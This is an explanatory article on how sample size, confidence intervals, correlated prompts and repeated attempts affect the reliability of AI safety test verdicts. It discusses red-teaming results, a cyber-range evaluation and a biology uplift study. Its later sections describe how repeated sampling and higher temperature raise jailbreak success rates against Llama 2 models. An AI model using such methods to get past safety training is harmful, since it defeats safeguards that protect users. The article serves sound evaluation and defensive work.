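# How additional test samples affect the reliability of AI safety verdicts

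## What a test-based verdict is and what more samples usually do

AI developers and outside evaluators mostly judge a model's safety by sampling. They can't test every request that users will send, so they test some, look at the responses and draw a conclusion about the rest. This conclusion, called a verdict, may be about a frequency ("this model gives harmful answers less than 3% of the time") or an ability ("this model can carry out that cyberattack"). People use it to decide whether to release or buy the model.

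When a verdict looks unreliable, testing more samples usually helps, but not always. To see when it fails, we first need to understand why it normally works.

### A test small enough to calculate

Suppose an evaluator sends a model n requests that the model should refuse. A grader, either a person or another AI model, counts k failures among the responses. The evaluator then applies a decision rule, written in advance for every possible sample size, that turns k and n into "pass" or "fail". In this example, a model is "safe" if it fails on fewer than 3% of all such requests, and the evaluator uses the simplest rule, which passes the model if fewer than 3% of the responses in the sample are failures.

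A trial is one independent run of the test procedure. Here that means one prompt with one response, though in other tests it can be a campaign of attacks by a human expert. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one trial produces the unwanted behaviour. The evaluator can't observe p directly, and can only estimate it with k/n, the number of failures divided by the number of trials.

MLCommons, an independent organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, runs a test of roughly this kind. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to medical advice without a disclaimer. A group of language models grades the responses, and the score is the share they judge unsafe. Thresholds turn the score into a grade. A model gets "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses are unsafe, and "Poor" if its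 unsafe rate is at least three times that of a reference system. The designers wanted one overall grade so that people without technical training could answer questions such as whether to release or buy a system.

### Two ways to be wrong

In the simple test with n = 100, a model passes if it fails at most twice. A model with a true failure rate of 2% is safe by the stated standard, but in 32% of such tests it will fail three or more times by chance and the evaluator will call it unsafe, which is a false alarm. A model with a true rate of 4% is unsafe, yet it will pass 23% of the time, and each of these results is a false pass. The test catches the 4% model in the remaining 77% of cases. This probability of detecting a real danger is called the test's power.

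Both mistakes come from random error, meaning chance differences in which prompts the evaluator picked and which responses the model gave. This error changes from one run of the test to the next, sometimes by a lot. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing test results, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

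Bias, unlike random error, pushes every run in the same direction. If the grader overlooks half of all failures, the 4% model looks like a 2% model. With 100 prompts, the evaluator would still fail it by luck about a third of the time, but with 10,000 the evaluator would almost always pass it.

### Why the error shrinks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population of questions that nobody has written down. On that view, k/n would come out slightly different with each new draw, and the standard error measures how much it typically varies. For pass/fail scores it takes a few lines to derive. A single trial counts as 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't, and the variance of such a number is p(1−p). If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for another, their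 variances add, so the count k has variance np(1−p). Dividing the count by n divides its variance by n². The square root of what remains is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for 100 prompts, 0.7 for 400 and 0.14 for 10,000. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. In a large sample, the estimate is within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time.

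The two kinds of mistake shrink along with it. These are direct calculations for the 3% rule:

| Prompts | Standard error at a true rate of 2% | False alarms, true rate 2% | False passes, true rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 points | 32% | 23% |
| 400 | 0.7 points | 11% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 points | under one in a million | under one in a million |

The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another, also shows this improvement. Two failures in 100 prompts are 1.9 times as probable if the true rate is 2% as they are if it is 4%, which is very weak evidence. Eight failures in 400 are the same proportion, but the ratio is about 13, because the ratios from separate batches multiply when the trials are independent.

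Developers publish such margins. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists a harmless-response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, on requests that violated the company's usage policy. That corresponds to a failure rate between 0.95% and 1.53%. If the margin is an ordinary 95% interval, the formula implies a sample of about 5,600 independent responses.

### Four ways of adding samples

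"More samples" can mean several things that are not interchangeable. Suppose the evaluator has already tried 400 prompts once each and can collect 3,600 more responses.

The simplest way to spend the money is on new prompts. With 4,000 of them, the standard error at a 2% rate falls to 0.22 percentage points, as the formula predicts.

The evaluator could instead keep the 400 prompts and collect ten responses to each. This is often cheaper, since somebody has to write prompts, but its value depends on how the failures are spread. If every prompt carries the same 2% risk, ten responses to each of 400 prompts are as good as 4,000 prompts. If 2% of the prompts make the model fail every time and the others never do, the nine extra responses per prompt are copies of the first, and the standard error stays at 0.7 points. Real tests fall between the two. Miller splits the variance of the estimate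 accordingly, for n prompts with K responses each:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{variance between prompts} + \frac{\text{average variance within a prompt}}{K}\right)$$

Raising K reduces only the second term. In his worked example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sampling two responses per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

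It would be a mistake to enter the repeated responses in the simple formula as 4,000 separate trials, or to treat similar prompts as separate trials. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when it accounted for the grouping.

Whether repeated responses are enough also depends on what the verdict is about. *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's announcement of a February 2026 publication, separates "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Repeating the list can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as an evaluator likes, but an estimate of generalized accuracy still has error from the choice of questions. The size of that error can vary between tests.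 In the institute's data, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about small tables and a set of logical arguments to check. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they met the same question again, but their results differed more from one question to another. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the table problems, and relatively more from repetition on the logic tasks.

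A third option is to allow each attacker more attempts. This suits red-teaming, where testers play the part of hostile users, because real attackers don't give up after one refusal. But it changes what is being measured. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, distinguishes the probability that a single attempt succeeds from the probability that at least one of K attempts does. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 64%. Both figures can be correct for the same model, so comparing them shows nothing about its safety. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, doesn't cover red-teaming but likewise cautions that in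 automated tests, how evaluators combine several responses to one item affects what they are measuring.

Finally, the evaluator can recruit more testers who work independently. Stanford AIMS Lab compares two plans that each take 50 hours: 50 people spend an hour each on a wide range of attacks, or five experts spend ten hours each on a single category. Neither plan is simply better, because the larger group covers more kinds of attack while the experts find harder ones. For a verdict about what a determined person could achieve, it makes sense to count each tester's whole campaign as one trial. The sample size is then 50 or five, even if the testers typed thousands of prompts, because prompts from one person tend to share that person's ideas and blind spots.

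### What a consistent rule leaves open

Statisticians call a decision rule consistent if its probability of giving the correct answer approaches 100% as the sample grows without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives a more exact version, in which for any true rate and any probability below 100%, there must be a sample size beyond which the rule gives the right verdict with at least that probability at every larger sample size. The 3% rule meets this condition for every true rate except exactly 3%, where its verdict stays close to a coin toss however large the sample.

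Consistency guarantees only that a rule will eventually give the right answer as the sample grows, not how many samples that will take. Nor does anything signal that the right answer has been reached, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes with William James's phrase "no bell tolls". Consistency also allows the rule to behave in any way before then, and philosophers have criticised long-run guarantees on this ground for decades. For example, an evaluator who passed every model on any sample below a million prompts, and looked at the results only for larger samples, would be using a rule just as consistent as the 3% rule.

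The chance of a correct verdict also doesn't have to rise steadily toward 100%. With the 3% rule, the chance of catching the 4% model drops from 77% at 100 prompts to 58% at 101, because three failures out of 101 are just under 3%.

When choosing a sample size, it matters whether a guarantee has to hold for each true rate separately or for all of them at once. Under the 3% rule, reducing the risk of a false pass to 5% takes roughly 1,000 prompts for a model with a true rate of 4%, about 81,000 at 3.1%, and nearly 8 million at 3.01%. Each of these models eventually gets the right verdict as prompts are added, but no single number of prompts is enough for all unsafe models, because a model's true rate can be arbitrarily close to 3%.

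Statisticians call a guarantee pointwise if the sample size it requires can depend on the true value, and uniform if one sample size works for every possible true value. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, point out that the error bound in a merely pointwise guarantee depends on the true value, which is "unfortunately, what we want to figure out in the first place". An evaluator who knew that the model's rate was 4% could work out that 1,000 prompts suffice, but would not need the test. *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026), an econometrics paper, gives a similar warning about tests meant to keep their error below a fixed limit. If the limit holds only pointwise, then at every sample size there may be some possible true value for which the test's error exceeds it. This is true of the 3% rule, because however many prompts the evaluator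 sends, some unsafe rate is so close to 3% that the model would pass almost half the time.

Under a uniform guarantee, the required sample size doesn't depend on the unknown failure rate. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) defines this as having, for each tolerable error, one sample size from which the rule stays within that error, whatever the truth is. The 3% rule can't meet this definition for every rate, but it can if the evaluator excludes the rates closest to the threshold. Zhang and Spirtes build such a gap into their own definition. Suppose the evaluator insists only on catching models that fail at least 4% of the time. Then the same 1,000 or so prompts are enough for all of them, because models with higher failure rates are easier to catch. However, the test then guarantees little about models that fail between 3% and 4% of the time.

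These calculations, including the reassuring last row of the table, depend on assumptions that the formula does not test. The trials must be independent, and the prompts must come from the population of requests that the verdict is about. The grader must be accurate, and *AILuminate* identifies inaccurate grading as the largest source of error seen in its own scores. The evaluator must also have fixed the decision rule and when to stop testing before seeing any results.

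## Stating the claim and calculating the sample size it needs

The number of trials an evaluator needs depends on the type of claim in the verdict. "This model fails on fewer than 1% of requests" is a claim about a rate. "The new model fails less often than the old one" is a claim about a difference, and "this model can break into a company network" is a claim that a capability exists. Ten trials can be plenty for a claim that a capability exists but nearly useless for a claim about a rate or a difference.

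### Ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and lets AI models attack them. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in three of its ten attempts.

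One success would have been enough to show that the capability exists, as long as it was genuine and not, for example, the result of a fault in the range. Reproducing it twice makes a fault less likely. Because "can" only means "at least sometimes", neither the seven failed attempts nor a thousand more failures would count against the claim.

The reverse claim, that a model can't do something, is much harder to support. A failed attempt shows only that the model didn't succeed that time, with those instructions, tools and budget. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at such attacks. AISI had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance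 was still improving at the cap. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The newer version may have been better, so this doesn't prove that the first one could have done it, but a verdict of "Mythos Preview cannot complete this attack" would soon have been out of date.

An existence claim also applies only to the conditions tested. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI claims only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks that someone has already given it access to.

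Three successes in ten attempts are much weaker evidence of the success rate, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65%. They are also a poor basis for comparing versions. The newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, two equally capable versions would have a 37% chance of showing a gap at least this large.

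### What a clean result excludes

Safety claims are often claims about a rate, and often rest on a clean result, in which the evaluator saw no failures at all. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the n trials are independent. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − p, so all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean result would be a surprising coincidence, and the evaluator can exclude that value of p at 95% confidence. The highest rate that survives is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ is exactly 0.05, which gives

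$$p_{upper} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the condition becomes np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, applies the bound to AI safety tests. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published the underlying result in a medical journal in 1983. One of Kaur's examples is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all 520, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174 requests. The rule of three gives almost the same answer, 0.58%, but it is less accurate for very small samples. After ten trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is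 26%.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate is above the limit, an evaluator using this method will wrongly declare it to be below the limit at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible the different rates were before the test.

An evaluator can use the formula to calculate how many trials a test needs. Excluding a failure rate of p requires at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) clean trials. This is 299 trials for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 29,956 for 0.01%, so excluding a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. Kaur examined eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven were large enough for a clean result to exclude a 1% failure rate, and none could exclude 0.1%.

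These sample sizes limit false passes but not false alarms. Suppose the standard is a failure rate below 1% and the evaluator requires 299 responses with no failures. A model with a true rate of 0.1% meets the standard, but it will still fail at least once in 26% of such tests. A model with a true rate of 0.5% also meets it, but will fail at least once in 78% of them.

To avoid this, the evaluator can plan to allow one failure. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with at most one failure takes 473 trials, and the model with the 0.1% rate now fails the test only 8% of the time. The evaluator has to choose this plan before the test. Starting with 299 trials and extending the sample after a failure gives the model a second chance to pass, which the 5% figure doesn't account for.

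### Intervals for small samples

When there are some failures, the evaluator wants a range of plausible failure rates instead of a single bound. Miller, whose paper helped bring error bars into AI evaluation, recommended the textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

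Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argued that many tests are too small for the textbook confidence interval. Its standard error depends on the observed failure rate, so when a test finds no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model never fails. To check less extreme cases, they picked true success rates at random, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook "95%" interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

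There are better intervals, and they are no harder to use. Wilson's interval keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but takes the standard error that the candidate rate implies, which isn't zero just because the sample was clean. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. It drops a candidate rate only if a result at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, would have a probability below 2.5%. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. These are the first two alongside the textbook interval:

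| Observed | Textbook interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 failure in 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 successes in 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |

The clean result has an upper limit of 3.6% here, whereas the formula for a clean result gives 2.95% for 100 trials. They differ because these intervals are two-sided and allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the formula allows the full 5% at the upper end. One-sided bounds make sense for a claim such as "fails less than 3% of the time", but evaluators have to say which kind they used, because only the one-sided bound supports the claim in this case.

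Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, because Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider on average than they need to be. For a ceiling on a dangerous failure rate, the extra width seems justified, because Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. Wilson's interval is approximate, and its coverage can fall below 95% at some rates.

For rare failures, the number of failures matters more than the number of trials, although the title of their paper suggests that a few hundred trials solve the problem. After 10,000 responses with no failures, the textbook interval still runs from 0% to 0%.

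### How strongly a clean result favours safety

An upper bound says which failure rates a clean result excludes. It doesn't say how strongly the result favours a safe model over an unsafe one. For that, Kaur uses the likelihood ratio. Take two hypotheses: the model fails at rate p, or it fails half as often, at p/2. The clean result is more probable under the safer hypothesis by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1-p/2}{1-p}\right)^n \approx e^{np/2}$$

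With 520 prompts and p = 1%, the factor is 13.7, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. With p = 0.1% the factor is 1.30, and with p = 0.01% it is 1.03, which is almost no evidence. The approximation shows why, since np is the number of failures the evaluator should expect from the worse model. If that number is about five, seeing no failures is informative, but if it is a twentieth, a clean result is likely under both hypotheses and hardly distinguishes them.

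At p = 1%, the evaluator needs 458 clean trials to multiply the odds of the safer hypothesis by ten. The number rises to 4,602 at p = 0.1% and 46,049 at p = 0.01%. How large a factor is enough depends on prior beliefs and on how harmful a false pass or a false alarm would be. Kaur assumes, without measuring it, that 100,000 trials is the most anyone could afford. Even that many clean trials would not double the odds of the safer hypothesis if p were below about one in 72,000.

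A single failure behaves differently. It is twice as probable per trial under the worse hypothesis, but the other n − 1 trials were clean and push the other way. The likelihood ratio in favour of the worse hypothesis is

$$2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}$$

At p = 0.1% and n = 520, the ratio for one failure is 1.54 and the ratio for a clean result is 1.30, so one failure is stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean result is for the lower one. As p falls, the ratio for one failure approaches 2 and the ratio for a clean result approaches 1. The two ratios are equal when p is about 0.69/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts.

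Above that rate, Kaur says, a clean result outweighs a single failure, and at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is right, but it's easy to miss that at 1% both results favour the lower, safer rate. A model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three times. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, and it is 6.8 times as probable under the lower one. One failure in 520 is evidence of the higher rate only if p is below roughly 0.27%.

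If the question is whether a model can ever produce some output, one reproduced example is very strong evidence. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio at 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would report such a success by mistake, so a 1% chance of a mistake gives a ratio of 100. When no trial produces the output, Kaur puts the ratio near 1 however many trials there are. This is true only because "can ever" sets no minimum rate, and any number of trials can miss an output that is rare enough. If the evaluator sets a minimum rate, such as one success in 1,000 tries with a given procedure, trials without a success become evidence that the model's rate is below it.

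Besides adding prompts, evaluators can get stronger evidence by using a testing procedure that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur extends the formula to any testing procedure by replacing the two failure rates with q₁, the probability that the procedure succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀, the probability that it appears to succeed against an acceptable one. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and appears to succeed against 10% of acceptable ones. The probability that it finds nothing is then 10% for a dangerous model and 90% for an acceptable one, so finding nothing is 9 times as likely if the model is acceptable. Getting the same ratio from a fixed list of prompts takes about 4,400 clean responses when the failure rates to distinguish are 0.1% and 0.05%.

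The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of acceptable ones has almost the same impressive record, yet its failure gives a ratio of only 1.5. Five such failures together give a ratio of 7.6, which is still less than the ratio from one failure of the first kind. In a caption, Kaur puts the difference between these two examples at two orders of magnitude, but this is a slip, because on Kaur's logarithmic scale one failed campaign of the first kind carries about five times as much evidence as one of the second.

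The percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To measure q₁, an evaluator has to run the same procedure on a model that is known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures catch them. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable. Without both numbers, a reader can't tell whether "our experts tried hard and found nothing" is strong evidence or almost none.

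### Counting trials

All these calculations assume that n is known, but it's often unclear what to count. The largest count is usually the number of prompts or responses, and it can be far too high.

Adaptive red-teaming is the clearest case of dependent samples, because the expert writes each prompt in light of the previous answer. Kaur also counts a whole campaign as one trial, and adds that another trial means starting over with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. If five experts each send 100 prompts and find nothing, counting prompts gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the chance that one prompt works, while counting campaigns gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that one expert succeeds. Only the second calculation uses trials that are independent of each other.

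Sampling several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. On Kaur's reading, Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each (1,640 in all), and reported four prompts for which the model gave something more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting each prompt as one trial gives a failure rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Kaur's remedy, which requires no extra testing, is to say whether the percentage refers to prompts or responses, and to publish either the correlation between responses to the same prompt or the number of independent trials the responses are equivalent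 to.

Between full independence and exact copies there is a middle ground, and survey statisticians have a formula for it. If an evaluator collects m prompts from each family of similar prompts, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. It is 0 if one result doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if all the results in a family are always the same. Dividing n by the design effect gives an effective sample size. If the 520 prompts are really 52 templates with ten variants each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. Using 274 in the formula for a clean result raises the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.1%.

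Kaur cautions that this last step is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean result. A beta-binomial model, in which every family has its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 0.8% in this example. The rough calculation therefore overstates the bound here, although ignoring the families would understate it. If ρ were 1, the evaluator would effectively have only 52 trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

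Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured these correlations on real tests of ability. In GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics template, ρ was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, which contains programming tasks from twelve software projects, the correlation within a project was about 0.04. With 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next. With 100 problems from ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. By the design-effect formula, those 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. On the programming test, 40 tasks from only two projects were still equivalent to about 26 tasks chosen at random.

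These are capability tests, and harmful requests may not have the same correlations. Still, the mathematics result is a reason for caution when someone writes fifty jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and has a program reword each one a hundred times.

Estimating ρ from the test itself, as the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends do in effect, works badly when there are few families. When Qiu resampled whole families from the test data, the resulting interval contained the right answer 85% of the time with ten templates, and never when all 40 programming tasks came from one project. Estimating ρ from earlier data worked better. On tests with few sources, using that estimate to widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect brought the share of intervals containing the right answer back to between 93% and 98%. The same correction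 failed for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, so it needs checking before use on a new kind of score.

If every response in a sample is harmless, the data contain no variation from which to estimate the correlation ρ. The evaluator has to take ρ from another source, such as a weaker model that failed on some of the same prompts, and assume that the two models' failures cluster in similar ways.

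### Comparing two systems

A claim that one model is safer than another usually needs the largest sample, because both estimates have random error and the difference between two low failure rates is small. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to detect a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, with 80% power and a 5% chance of declaring an improvement where there is none. With 520 prompts, the power is 23%. A test can therefore be large enough to show that a new model fails less than 1% of the time but far too small to show that it improves on the old one.

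The table compares the numbers of independent trials required. The first two rows assume a clean result, and the last uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is below p (95% confidence) | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Evidence favours p/2 over p by a factor of ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| One model fails at p and another at p/2 (80% power) | 3,700 per model | 37,000 per model | 371,000 per model |

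Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two scores on each prompt and calculating the standard error of those differences, which cancels out the difficulty the models share. In his example, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, this cuts the variance of the comparison by a third, and an evaluator needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points with 80% power. The reduction can be larger for rare failures. If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other also fails, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 1,350 shared prompts instead of 3,679 for each model, though the failures of real models will rarely overlap so completely.

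Trials cost more when each one is a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work that could be relevant to making a virus. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without human guidance. Seventy-six could use the internet, and 77 could use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Each participant counted as one trial, even though those with AI access sent an average of 23 prompts a day.

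Four of the 77 participants with AI access completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the completion rate to about a quarter, and also with AI access more than doubling it.

The researchers calculated the sample size in advance, and their calculation was correct for the success rates they assumed. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and detecting that difference with 90% power takes about 75 people per group. But the tasks were much harder than they or the experts they consulted had expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, they estimated that the study had 36% power to detect an effect if AI access doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate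 to about 12%, and 73% power if it tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

Whether the result excludes the effect the researchers planned for depends on whether that effect is stated as a difference or a ratio. They had planned for a gain of about 22 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points worse to 7 points better, which excludes a gain of that size. But they had also planned for a ratio of about 2.1 between the groups, which the result does not exclude. They conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That is fair if "substantially" means by 20 points, but not if it means that twice as many people succeed. For a catastrophic risk, the ratio may be more important, since doubling a small number of capable attackers could matter a great deal.

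Other measurements in the experiment point to a modest benefit. Of the participants with AI access, 69% succeeded at the cell-growing task, against 55% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Counting steps uses information that a pass/fail outcome discards, which helps when hardly anyone finishes. However, the researchers designed this analysis after the low completion rates had become a problem, and getting further through a protocol isn't the same as producing a virus. A pooled estimate, also made after the fact, was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

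The experiment also tested a narrower claim than "AI models can't help people make viruses". It measured the average effect of mid-2025 models on beginners with four hours of training in using them, and 40% of these beginners never uploaded an image to the models. A few skilled users could get far more help without changing that average much, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Even measuring the average effect precisely would take a much larger experiment. With completion rates this low, detecting a true doubling with the 90% power the researchers had planned for would take roughly 350 people in each group.

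## Estimating risk over many attempts and rare failures

The sample-size calculations so far concern the chance of failure in a single trial. For persistent attackers and heavily used models, the chance of at least one failure in K attempts matters more. If each attempt independently produces a failure with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which rises with K even though the model stays the same.

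### Two models with the same failure rate

A model's average failure rate isn't enough to work out this chance. An "even" model that fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt has the same average failure rate as a "patchy" model that fails 10% of the time on one prompt in 100 and never on the rest. The table shows the share of prompts that produce at least one failure for each model.

| Attempts per prompt | Even model | Patchy model |
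|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

Someone who sends one particular harmful request 1,000 times will probably get an answer from the even model. In 99 cases out of 100, they will never get one from the patchy model, but anyone who finds out which prompts are weak in that model needs only about ten attempts.

Suppose an "even" model fails on every prompt with probability 0.1%, while a "patchy" model fails 10% of the time on the 1% of prompts that are weak and never on the rest. Testing new prompts once each can't distinguish the two models, however many prompts are used. A new prompt fails with probability 0.1% in both, so 10,000 prompts yield about ten failures from either, and any given number of failures is as likely from one model as from the other. To see the difference, the evaluator has to repeat prompts. Sending 100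 prompts 100 times each also produces ten failures on average, but the even model spreads them over nine or ten prompts, while the patchy model's failures, when there are any, usually come from one or two. However, a sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no weak prompt. Trying new prompts until one fails and then repeating that one usually takes far fewer responses. Twenty more responses to it will include another failure 88% of the time if the model is patchy and 2% of the time if it is even.

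A claim about persistent attackers therefore needs repeated prompts as well as new ones.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is normally the share of goals the attacker achieved, where a goal is one harmful request, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. Researchers allow different numbers of attempts per goal, and allowing more can by itself raise the rate.

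Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of these rates meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities make sense to compare. The second is that each reported rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Larger samples do not help meet either condition.

One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison of two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the method with the higher rate, the researchers who ran the comparison generated 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if it was harmful. For the other method, they generated one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.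 Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

They then tested how much of the advantage came from repetition. Using 100 harmful requests and two sizes of Llama 2, they collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, which include the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words). The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 climbed as the settings became more random. The extra randomness made the model less patchy, in the sense used above, because it lowered the success probability of many requests but raised others from practically zero to slightly above it.

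Repeating a request unchanged can look like a strong attack. Researchers collected 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on this model with about the same number of attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap may mean little. Still, it seems fair to ask, as the researchers do, that anyone who claims a new attack works should show that it beats repeating the original request.

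The requests themselves can make a rate invalid. Those 160 requests included ten about political activities that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Answering the allowed requests is not a failure, however often the evaluator repeats them. A grader that makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's can also make the models' rates appear to differ when they don't.

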